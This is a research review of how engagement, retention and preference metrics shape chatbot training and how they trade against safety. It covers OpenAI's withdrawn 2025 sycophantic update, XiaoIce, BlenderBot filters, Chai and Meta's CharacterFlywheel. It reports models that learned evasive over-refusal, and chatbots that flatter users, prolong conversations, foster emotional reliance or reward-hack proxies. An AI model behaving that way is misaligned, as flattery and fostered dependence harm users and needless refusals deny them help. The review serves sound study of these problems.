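# Engagement Metrics and Safety in the Optimization of Conversational AI

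## What engagement, retention and preference ratings measure

Companies revise the large language models behind most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, every few months. To judge whether a new version is better than the old one, developers usually measure how safe its replies are and how much people like and use it. Liking and use serve as proxies for usefulness, which is much harder to observe.

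In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing among several candidate updates to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users who tried one candidate preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off because it seemed to prolong conversations and praise users too much. OpenAI gave more weight to the user data, released the update, and withdrew it within days.

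### From raw text to release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue a document but converses poorly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. Developers first train the model on example replies written by people and by other models, then use reinforcement learning. The model produces replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes higher-rated replies more likely.

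People can't rate replies fast enough to supply all the scores developers need, so developers often train a separate reward model on past ratings or user behavior. This model predicts what rating a new reply would get or how users would respond to it. Developers then use its scores to train the chatbot or to choose among the chatbot's replies. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and the weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

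A candidate model has to pass several tests before release. In 2025, OpenAI used sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations and, last, an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive models Meta built for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In its A/B tests, the team typically put 10 percent of traffic in each group and read the result after a week.

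Measures of how much people like and use a chatbot serve both as a reward during training and as evidence in testing. This is a weakness if both draw on the same kind of data, because a chatbot that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them, whatever else has changed about it.

### Annotators, users and logs

Paid annotators are the most controllable source. An annotator usually reads part of a conversation, sees two possible next replies, and picks one. The question they are asked varies. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared a machine's answer with one from a real user of a discussion platform, without knowing which was which, and chose the answer they would "prefer to like or endorse". Meta's annotators ranked replies by engagingness, meaning how much a person would want to keep talking to the chatbot. Some worked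 from stored conversations, and others chatted live and judged each turn as it came. They also marked false refusals, where the chatbot declined a harmless request.

Such judgments cover a single reply or at most a session, and annotators don't need the answer for a problem of their own. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), two annotators ranked pairs of replies from chatbots that offered emotional support or asked for charitable donations. When they disagreed with a ranking that accounted for how the conversation continued, they often called a tie, perhaps because they couldn't foresee where each reply would lead. Annotators also disagree with one another. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. A reward model trained on a randomly chosen verdict for each pair matched a single annotator about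 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and about 71 percent of the time on the pairs where all three agreed.

Users of the product also rate replies, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply or by choosing between two shown side by side. "Preference rating" covers these responses as well as the annotators' choices. Users at least know what they wanted, and OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the ratings come only from users who press the button, and they press it at particular moments. Nie and colleagues found that users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings comes to favor long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, while saying thank you and good night,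 which trains the model to flatter. These ratings also don't measure whether the advice still looked good a week later.

Engagement and retention are calculated from usage logs, without asking users for their opinions. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by messages sent, conversation length or days active. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day, a week or a month. OpenAI adopted these measures fairly late. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month, and that colleagues accustomed to judging research demonstrations asked why it would matter whether people used the product.

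How a log measure is defined can change what it rewards. Meta's A/B tests report engagement breadth, roughly the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Depth can rise when a product loses light users, because they no longer count toward the average. For example, a test might follow four users for a week. One writes every day and sends 70 messages, one writes on three days and sends 10, and two never open the app. Breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36 percent, and depth is 40 messages. If the three-day user does not use the app the next week and the others behave as before, breadth falls to 25 percent but depth rises to 70 messages.

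The time window also matters. Meta's social chat team recorded whether a user carried on within ten minutes of a reply. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, another Meta group, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours, and checked its scores against seven-day A/B results. The uncorrected scores were a poor guide to those results. Over 113 comparisons, they gave 72 firm predictions about which version would gain engagement, of which 24 were right and 31 were backwards. In the other 17, the live test showed no clear difference. All 31 reversals came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers, and a correction that used the tier, among other information available before the test, removed all of them. Li and colleagues did not test the classifier and the six-hour window separately, so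 the errors may be due more to the classifier than to the window.

Logs do not record users' reasons, so someone who gets the right answer immediately and closes the app leaves much the same data as someone who gave up.

In a hypothetical comparison of these sources, a developer tests two versions of a chatbot. Version A answers a question in full and stops. Version B is warmer. It compliments the user, spreads the answer over several replies and ends each reply with a question. The developer shows annotators 100 pairs of replies and gives each version to 1,000 users.

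| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices, out of 100 pairs | 58 | 42 |
| Thumbs-up, out of 50 rated replies | 40 | 45 |
| Messages per user, first week | 12 | 18 |
| Users active in the fourth week, out of 1,000 | 430 | 390 |

Annotators prefer A because they see its complete answer next to B's partial one. Users give B better thumbs ratings because it compliments them just before they rate it. B leads in the usage logs after a week because the same task takes more messages, but A leads after a month because some of B's users have tired of it. A team that used a one-week test would ship B, although none of the four rows shows which version gave better advice.

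### What "safe" means

Safety, like engagement, can mean several things. It can mean that a chatbot produces no offensive content, such as slurs or abuse. It can also mean that the chatbot gives no help with dangerous acts, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the safety evaluations able to block a launch focused mostly on direct harms by a malicious user, which largely fits this second meaning. A third meaning is that the user's relationship with the chatbot does not itself harm the user. That harm might come through sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, or through emotional reliance, which is a dependence on the chatbot for support or company that crowds out other sources or is hard to stop.

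Companies were slower to look for psychological harm to users than for other harms. In spring 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

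The usefulness of an engagement figure depends on which harms "safety" covers. A developer can reduce offensive content and dangerous help by making the chatbot refuse more, but a chatbot that refuses everything is useless, so it makes sense to also measure whether people still want to use it. When the harm comes from the user's relationship with the chatbot, favoring higher engagement can make the harm worse, because the flattery or dependence that hurts the user may be what brings the user back.

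### Proxies, and pushing them too far

All of these measures are proxies, quantities measured in place of what one cares about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs the way the true objective would. A proxy may rank everyday replies well enough but misrank the unusual ones that heavy training produces.

Over-optimization means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the standard picture, based on earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues. Those experiments used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained a proxy to imitate it. As training raised the proxy score, the gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler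 divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities for replies differ from those of the starting model. Past some point, the gold score fell.

More ratings move that point outward, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues find that with M comparisons, the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so developers should let K grow only about as fast as log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by a factor of about 1.4. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though these also used a large model in place of human judges.

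Meta ran into over-optimization with the twelfth version of its social chat model. On user traffic, the reward model favored the new version over its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65 percent for earlier versions that had done well. In the A/B test, however, engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reward model had stopped tracking engagement, a problem the A/B test revealed. Engagement also differs from what people get out of the product, but an A/B test that measures engagement can't detect that gap because it uses engagement as the standard.

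That further gap concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people intend and value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models to understand "human intentions and values", not just interpret the instructions they receive. A chatbot trained to bring people back may do what its training rewarded and still fail to meet that standard.

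### When returning is a good sign

Engagement can be a fair sign of usefulness, but in some cases it is itself the problem. People mostly stop using tools that don't work, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return because it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Some products almost require users to return. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) concerns Ash, a mental health support chatbot that can hardly help someone who leaves after one conversation. Ash users who engaged more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, but this is an association, and people who are already getting better may find it easier to keep showing up. The developers did not train for retention alone; they paired it with signals of user welfare that limit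 how the chatbot may raise retention.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states an intention to optimize for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That phrase leaves open how to tell beneficial time from the rest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Under this standard, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. To apply it, a developer would have to ask users what they think of their own use, or find out how they are doing some months later, because daily visit counts don't distinguish visits made out of compulsion from visits made for a good answer.

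## How engagingness came to be plotted against safety

### Conversation length as a goal

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014. By July 2018 it had 660 million users, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). The developers of a ticket-booking bot can count how often it books the right ticket, but a companion has no task to complete. The XiaoIce team therefore proposed measuring success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting, and set out to maximize it over the long run. In their formal description, at each turn the system picks a skill, such as small talk or music, and then a reply. The user's response supplies a reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected number of turns.

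The average rose from 5 turns for the first version to 23 for the fourth, in August 2016. It then stayed at 23 while the number of users more than quadrupled. In the team's user study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could easily inflate this number without helping users. If it keeps asking users what they mean, they will often write another message. A skill that controls the lights lowers the number, because it helps the user and ends the exchange. The team therefore averaged the number over one to six months and also counted active users, reasoning that few people return to a dull chatbot. This accounts for boredom, but not for users who keep returning when they would be better off staying away.

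The longest text conversation on record lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier overview, presents such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. By the time of the longer paper, the team had set a 30-minute timeout on each session to protect users' health. Zhou and colleagues also worried that a personality more perfect than any human's might addict users, and that some might cut themselves off from other people. They responded with breaks and design rules but kept conversation length as the measure of success.

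### The bot that always says "I don't know"

Google's Meena was designed instead to converse like a person. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context.

"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" rated replies for specificity as well as sensibleness because a chatbot can make sense by saying almost nothing. It demonstrated this with GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70 percent of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. None of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, so its average across the two scores was 35 percent, compared with 51 percent for DialoGPT.

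Meena scored 79 percent on this average in live conversations, people scored 86 percent, and XiaoIce scored 31 percent. Adiwardana and colleagues caution that the comparison with XiaoIce favors Meena, since XiaoIce's makers had optimized it for long-term engagement. They did not score safety separately, but used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to remove possibly toxic or sensitive replies before anyone saw them.

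Facebook's BlenderBot followed later that year. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) made engagingness a main measure because they thought it better reflected whether a person would be interested in talking to the chatbot. Evaluators read two finished conversations, each with a different chatbot, and answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The wording came from earlier research, which had tuned it to maximize agreement among evaluators. Evaluators chose BlenderBot over Meena 75 percent of the time.

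The evaluators had taken part in neither conversation, so their answers were guesses about how much they would enjoy a future one. The question also didn't cover whether the chatbot was correct or useful. The answers depended heavily on how much the chatbot wrote. In one experiment, Roller and colleagues required replies to be at least 20 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Evaluators preferred this version 83 percent of the time over one with no minimum.

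Roller and colleagues checked safety separately, by running a classifier over the replies of a small version of the model. The classifier flagged 9.5 percent of replies to Reddit conversations, which contain a lot of abuse, and 1.6 percent of replies to more polite conversations written by crowdworkers. They did not weigh these figures against engagingness.

### Two axes on one chart

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook plotted engagingness on one axis and safety on the other, so that the best chatbot would sit in the top right corner. They used both measures because a chatbot that, much like GenericBot, responds to everything by saying it doesn't know how to respond will offend nobody, and a safety score alone would rank it first. A chatbot willing to discuss anything runs more risk of saying something offensive. Xu and colleagues did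 not assume that improving one quality had to worsen the other, and they aimed for a chatbot as engaging as BlenderBot and safer.

For the engagingness axis, the researchers reused the question about a long conversation to compare each new version with plain BlenderBot. For safety, they built an adversarial test. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a range of chatbots and tried to goad them into offensive replies. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe and, for the unsafe ones, guessed how much of the population would object. The researchers used most of the resulting 5,784 conversations as training data and held some back. In the final test, each chatbot wrote the next reply to 180 held-back conversations, and three people judged every reply.

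Plain BlenderBot gave an acceptable reply 55 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues tried two main ways to improve on that.

One was a two-stage system in which BlenderBot writes a reply and a separate classifier checks both the user's message and the reply. If the classifier flags either as unsafe, the system discards the reply and changes the subject to a random topic from a list of harmless ones. With a classifier trained on existing collections of offensive text, 87.2 percent of replies were acceptable. The figure rose to 94.4 percent when the team also trained the classifier on the conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

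The other way was to build safety into the model, since anyone who downloads an open model can delete a separate filter. The team ran a classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, then trained the chatbot on the altered data. This gave the chatbot practice at responding harmlessly to hostile messages, which deleting those examples would not have done. The best of these models reached 78.3 percent.

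The table gives the main results. An engagingness figure of 50 percent means evaluators liked the new version and plain BlenderBot equally.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under provocation | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | n/a | n/a |
| With basic safety filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With filter trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
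| With sensitive-topic filter only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| With provocation and topic filters | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Best baked-in model | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |

Only one engagingness figure in the table, the topic filter's 37 percent, differs significantly from an even split. A baked-in model that gave a canned apology instead of changing the topic also lost significantly, with 40 percent. Xu and colleagues concluded that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging, and recommended the filter trained on provocations.

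The safety gain is clearly large, at least for provocations of this kind. But the classifier had trained on conversations much like those in the test, and the provocations had been written against a mixture of chatbots, so someone attacking the filtered version directly might have more success. Xu and colleagues found that crowdworkers got better at provoking a particular chatbot as a conversation went on, apparently because they had learned its weak points.

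The finding on engagingness is weaker than it looks. Evaluators judged engagingness from ordinary, friendly conversations, in which the best filter changed the subject in only 0.3 percent of replies (last column), so the filtered and unfiltered chatbots were almost the same. The test shows that a filter barely affects engagingness when it rarely acts. It did little to measure how people feel when they bring up something difficult and the chatbot changes the subject. The topic filter, which acted far more often, did score lower on engagingness. But a version that combined it with the basic safety filter also changed the subject in 8 percent of replies and tied with plain BlenderBot, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

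A 45–55 split was not statistically significant in the test, so a modest but real loss could have gone unnoticed.

### What the safety axis left out

Safety on this chart mostly meant not saying offensive things. The topic filter also made the chatbot avoid politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, sexual content and dating. Avoiding medical questions prevents bad medical advice, but the test did not reward good advice. Xu and colleagues said that responding to users who express an intention to harm themselves is an important part of safety, but they did not address it in this work. They also acknowledged that their judges were all English speakers in the United States, and that relying on agreement among judges could miss content that offends minorities. Their safest version still failed 3.4 percent of the time when provoked, and they asked what level of safety would be enough.

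The chart also does not measure emotional reliance. A chatbot that is never rude and that a lonely person finds very hard to stop talking to would appear in the top right corner.

### From engaging to helpful

As chatbots became assistants, researchers began to replace engagingness with helpfulness. Partway through this change, Google's *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) kept Meena's scores for sensible and specific replies and added one for interestingness. Crowdworkers marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Thoppilan and colleagues wanted to maximize this quality "distinctly from its ability to engage the user in further interaction".

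"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" scored safety separately, against a written list of objectives covering harmful suggestions, unfair bias and offensive language. For versions of LaMDA with a particular job, such as teaching, it also measured helpfulness. A reply counted as helpful only if users looked up the information themselves, found it correct, and considered the reply helpful.

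At Anthropic, helpfulness became the main counterpart to safety. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two datasets. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with any task that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In others, they tried to draw out harmful replies, such as abuse or help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The team then trained reward models on these choices. A model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so the two goals conflicted. A model trained on both kinds learned to favor helping in most cases and politely refusing harmful requests.

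The meaning of safety had changed, and so had the quality it was weighed against. When safety means avoiding insults, the worry is that the conversation will be dull, but when it means refusing to help with a robbery, the worry is that the chatbot will also refuse innocent requests.

Bai and colleagues soon produced evasive models by accident. Some of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, because the model only has to recognize a risky request, and it earns a high harmlessness score every time. The way they collected data made the problem worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, so the data showed the model what to avoid but not how to respond well to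 a harmful request. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains the problem with a request and perhaps talks the user out of it. As a partial fix, they trained on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, kept the two kinds of data separate. It started with a model trained only to be helpful, then trained it to be harmless, largely using AI feedback instead of human judgments of harm.

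Touvron, Martin and colleagues, in *Llama 2* (2023), described a family of models that Meta let anyone download. They trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a single model might struggle to judge both well. They also measured false refusals, which became more common as they added safety data. False refusals remained rare on ordinary requests but were much more frequent on harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" sweet recipe. The false refusal rate measured how much caution reduced helpfulness more directly than engagingness could.

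Most of this work still measured helpfulness by preference ratings. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. Helpfulness is a better quality to measure than engagingness, but the ratings behind it have the same limits.

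Engagingness remained a natural measure for chatbots meant for companionship, and Meta used it again when it later built a production system for its social characters.

### One tradeoff or two?

In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) equate the older tradeoff between safety and engagingness with the newer one between harmlessness and helpfulness. They write that a chatbot that constantly apologizes may be safe but is not very interesting or engaging, and that people usually call this the "harmless vs. helpful tradeoff", citing Bai and colleagues.

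They are right about the constantly apologizing chatbot. It is both boring and useless, so either measure would detect it. Researchers first wanted the extra axis to catch this kind of chatbot, which is probably why the labels could change so easily.

In other cases, engagement scores do not reflect how much a reply helps the user. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a model trained to change the subject scored better on engagingness than one trained to give a canned apology. For someone who needs medical advice, a change of subject is no more helpful than an apology. The XiaoIce team saw that skills that completed a task quickly helped users but shortened the conversation. A developer who trained on turns per session alone would have had a reason to remove those skills.

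Meade and colleagues' own results show a smaller gap of this sort. They put ten sample conversations with safe responses into the prompt of OPT-30B, an openly available language model, to steer its replies. Human judges then compared these replies with those of the plain model, which had no samples in its prompt. On one set of unsafe conversations, judges found the steered replies more coherent in 54 percent of comparisons, against 14 percent for the plain model, and more prosocial in 71 percent, against 9. But they found the plain model more engaging, by 46 percent to 35, with the rest ties. On a second set, the steered model was also judged more engaging, by 54 percent to 27. Meade and colleagues say their method reduces toxicity without making replies less engaging, but in this comparison that holds for only one of the two sets.

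Safety can trade off against helpfulness or against engagingness, and the two tradeoffs overlap when the chatbot is evasive. The difference between them matters most when a developer tries to raise the metric rather than just using it as a check. A team optimizing for helpfulness, even if measured imperfectly, has reason to answer the question and let the user leave, while a team optimizing for engagingness has reason to keep the user talking.

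### Ways to combine two goals

When one version is safer and another is more engaging or helpful, a developer needs a rule for choosing between them, which a chart does not provide. Several rules are available, and they give quite different results. Below, U(y) is the score of a reply y for engagingness or helpfulness, and S(y) is its safety score, where higher is safer.

The simplest is a filter. The system discards every reply whose safety score falls below a threshold τ and picks the best of what remains:

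maximize U(y) among replies with S(y) ≥ τ

LaMDA generated several candidate replies, dropped those with low predicted safety, and ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is the predicted probability that a crowdworker would apply that label. A reply that failed the safety filter could not be chosen, however interesting it was. But safety was not part of the sum, so a reply that barely passed the filter was ranked no lower for it than one that was perfectly safe. Xu and colleagues' two-stage system also filters for safety, but it generates only one candidate and changes the subject if that candidate fails.

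A weighted sum takes those differences into account:

maximize U(y) + w × S(y)

The weight w is how much usefulness or appeal the developer will give up for a unit of safety. Suppose a user asks which painkillers are safe to take together, and the chatbot has three possible replies, with made-up scores.

| Reply | U | S | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 2 | Sum, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively answer, omits a warning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 3.90 |
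| Plainer answer, includes the warning | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 2.40 | 4.95 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 5.05 |

Only an intermediate weight gives the user what they needed, because a low weight selects the reply without the warning and a high one selects the refusal. Choosing the weight is difficult because the two scores come from different models and have no natural common unit. Sometimes the weight is implicit. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both kinds of data, so the proportions of the data, and of the prompts used in training, served as w. When their models became too cautious, they changed the proportions.

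Llama 2 used a switch between its two reward models. In simplified form:

reward = S(y) if the prompt is marked as risky or S(y) < 0.15; otherwise U(y)

During training, a reply is judged only on safety if the prompt is risky or the reply looks unsafe, and only on helpfulness otherwise. The developer therefore doesn't have to trade one against the other on every reply. The rule resembles a filter, but it applies during training instead of when the model answers.

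A constraint asks for the highest possible usefulness while harm stays under a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues proposed this for chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, and trained a reward model R on the former and a cost model C on the latter. With c as the limit, the problem is:

maximize the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ c

To solve it, they turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

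maximize (average of R) − λ × (average of C − c)

This has the form of a weighted sum, but the developer no longer has to guess the weight, λ. Training raises λ when average cost is over the limit, which increases the penalty, and lowers λ when cost is under the limit, which puts more emphasis on helpfulness. The developer chooses how much harm is tolerable, which people can at least debate, and training finds the weight that enforces that limit.

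The weakness of this method is that it limits only the average cost. Suppose C is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, and the limit is 0.01. Out of 1,000 conversations, 10 are with people in distress, and the chatbot gives 5 of them a harmful reply. The average cost is 0.005, which is within the limit, even though half of the distressed users were answered harmfully. A developer that can identify such users can set a separate limit for them, but no limit can control harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

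The last rule is a gate before launch. It applies to a finished model M, and a developer may require several tests at once:

release M only if it passes every safety test; among the models that pass, choose the one with the highest U

A gate, meaning a safety test that a model must pass however popular it is, is easy to explain and hard to negotiate around. The developer also doesn't have to measure safety and popularity on the same scale. But passing by a wide margin earns no credit, so once several candidates have passed, popularity alone can decide between them. Any harm without its own test then has no influence on the choice, as was the case with emotional reliance at OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

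## Training a chatbot on signals of continued use

With a launch gate, companies use engagement metrics only after training, to choose among finished models. Some companies use these metrics during training to shape the chatbot's replies.

### Chai: labels from what users do next

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters made by other users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) is an early public account of how the company trained on user behavior. Irvine and colleagues assume that a chatbot for casual conversation is meant to entertain, and that users show how entertaining it is by continuing to chat and coming back. Annotators are slow and expensive, whereas the app already logs this behavior.

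The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversational data made it bland. The team then collected 50 million chatbot replies, each with the conversation before it and a record of what the user did next. A simple rule turned that record into a label:

label = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply; otherwise 0

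With K set to 2, the rule labels the first eight replies in a conversation with ten chatbot replies 1 and the last two 0. Nobody checks whether the first eight were good. The rule also treats the last two replies as the cause of the user's departure, although the user may have left for an unrelated reason, such as dinner.

A reward model learned to predict this label from a reply and the text before it. In many of the tests it was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, much smaller than the chatbot. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, and Chai's app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not retrain the chatbot. It changes only which of the chatbot's possible replies people see, but it acts on every message. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 percent. It also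 took four times as much computation, and users dislike waiting. When the team deliberately added a one-second delay, conversations got 3 percent shorter.

Irvine and colleagues tested each reward model on randomly chosen users for at least twelve hours and compared the average length of conversations. They then tested the most promising models for thirty days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached 51 percent with 12 million examples. In their summary, they give the gain as up to 70 percent, which may combine the results of separate tests.

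The team also tried star ratings as labels. The app asks for a rating on 5 percent of replies, but 84 percent of ratings were the top mark, and a reward model trained to predict the top mark barely lengthened conversations. The button that lets users ask for a different reply provided a more useful label, since users presumably press it when a reply disappoints them. One thirty-day experiment compared three reward models with no reward model.

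| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Users may also respond to a reply because it confused or provoked them, so continuing a conversation is weak evidence that they liked the reply. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is fairly reliable, but the difference between the last two is doubtful. All the figures are relative changes, so a 30 percent gain would raise retention from, say, 10 percent of users to 13 percent.

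Irvine and colleagues report no measure of safety or of how users were doing. Their main measure also left out the heaviest use. Of 531,044 conversations recorded for one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 percent, or about 6,400, had more than 500. Because a few very long conversations can distort an average, the team reasonably dropped every conversation of more than 100 messages. But if some users were coming to rely on the app emotionally, those long conversations are the first place to look for them.

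### What Chai counted as safe

Chai dealt with safety in two other papers. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, tested whether making a chatbot safer drives users away. They scored safety with a classifier that estimates how likely a reply is to be toxic. A score of 100 percent would mean that the classifier gave every reply a zero chance of being toxic. They tested five versions of the chatbot on separate groups of new users. The app lets people rewrite a character's reply, and some versions were trained on these edits.

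| Version | Safety score | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | baseline |
| Then on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then on users' edits, without the unsafe ones | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All users' edits, plus a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that moderation can make users more likely to stay. The last two rows support this, but the third and fourth rows are evidence against it, since the version trained on every edit, including unsafe ones, kept more users than the version trained only on safe edits. Both gaps are about 7 points. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, and if these were as wide as in Chai's other retention test, either gap could be due to chance.

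For the platform as a whole, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, used a cruder measure, the daily share of words in conversations that appear on a list of terms for hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The share fell after three major updates, and they took this as evidence that the model was safe to deploy. This measure rises when a chatbot responds with care, and in plain words, to someone who mentions suicide, but doesn't register a character politely telling a lonely user that nobody else understands them. Chai also screened new characters before publishing them by running them on thousands of logged conversations and classifying their replies. Neither paper has any data on users' well-being.

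### Meta's monthly cycle

Chai's method chooses among replies the existing chatbot generates, while Meta's CharacterFlywheel changes the model itself. The Meta team repeated the whole process roughly once a month after the public launch in July 2024.

At the start of each cycle, the team selects recent conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and adjusts the mix. At least 10 percent of the samples must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no single character may supply more than 3 percent. Annotators then rank pairs of replies by engagingness. The team discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, since a reward model could otherwise learn to score replies by their emoji count.

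A ranking gives only a winner, whereas training needs a score for every reply. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gets from one to the other. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of reply A beating reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores, each reply wins half the time. If A's score is one point higher, A wins 73 percent of the time, and with a two-point lead it wins 88 percent. The reward model learns its scores by minimizing a loss, a number that is large when its scores disagree with the annotator:

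loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the annotator chose A. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score and lowers B's.

The loss depends only on the difference in score between two replies to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. This made low scores an unreliable way to find prompts that the chatbot handled badly, which the team wanted to train on. Long conversations got low scores regardless of quality, and selecting for low scores picked role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. The team switched to prompts on which the chatbot's sampled replies varied most in score.

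Reward models of this kind also become less accurate over time. Nie and colleagues trained one on rankings collected up to late September 2024. It agreed with annotators 61 percent of the time on new rankings from that batch's live chats, but only 50 to 51 percent of the time on live chats from the next three batches, which is no better than chance. This is a good reason to repeat the cycle often, and it also means that a reward model is least reliable on the newest conversations.

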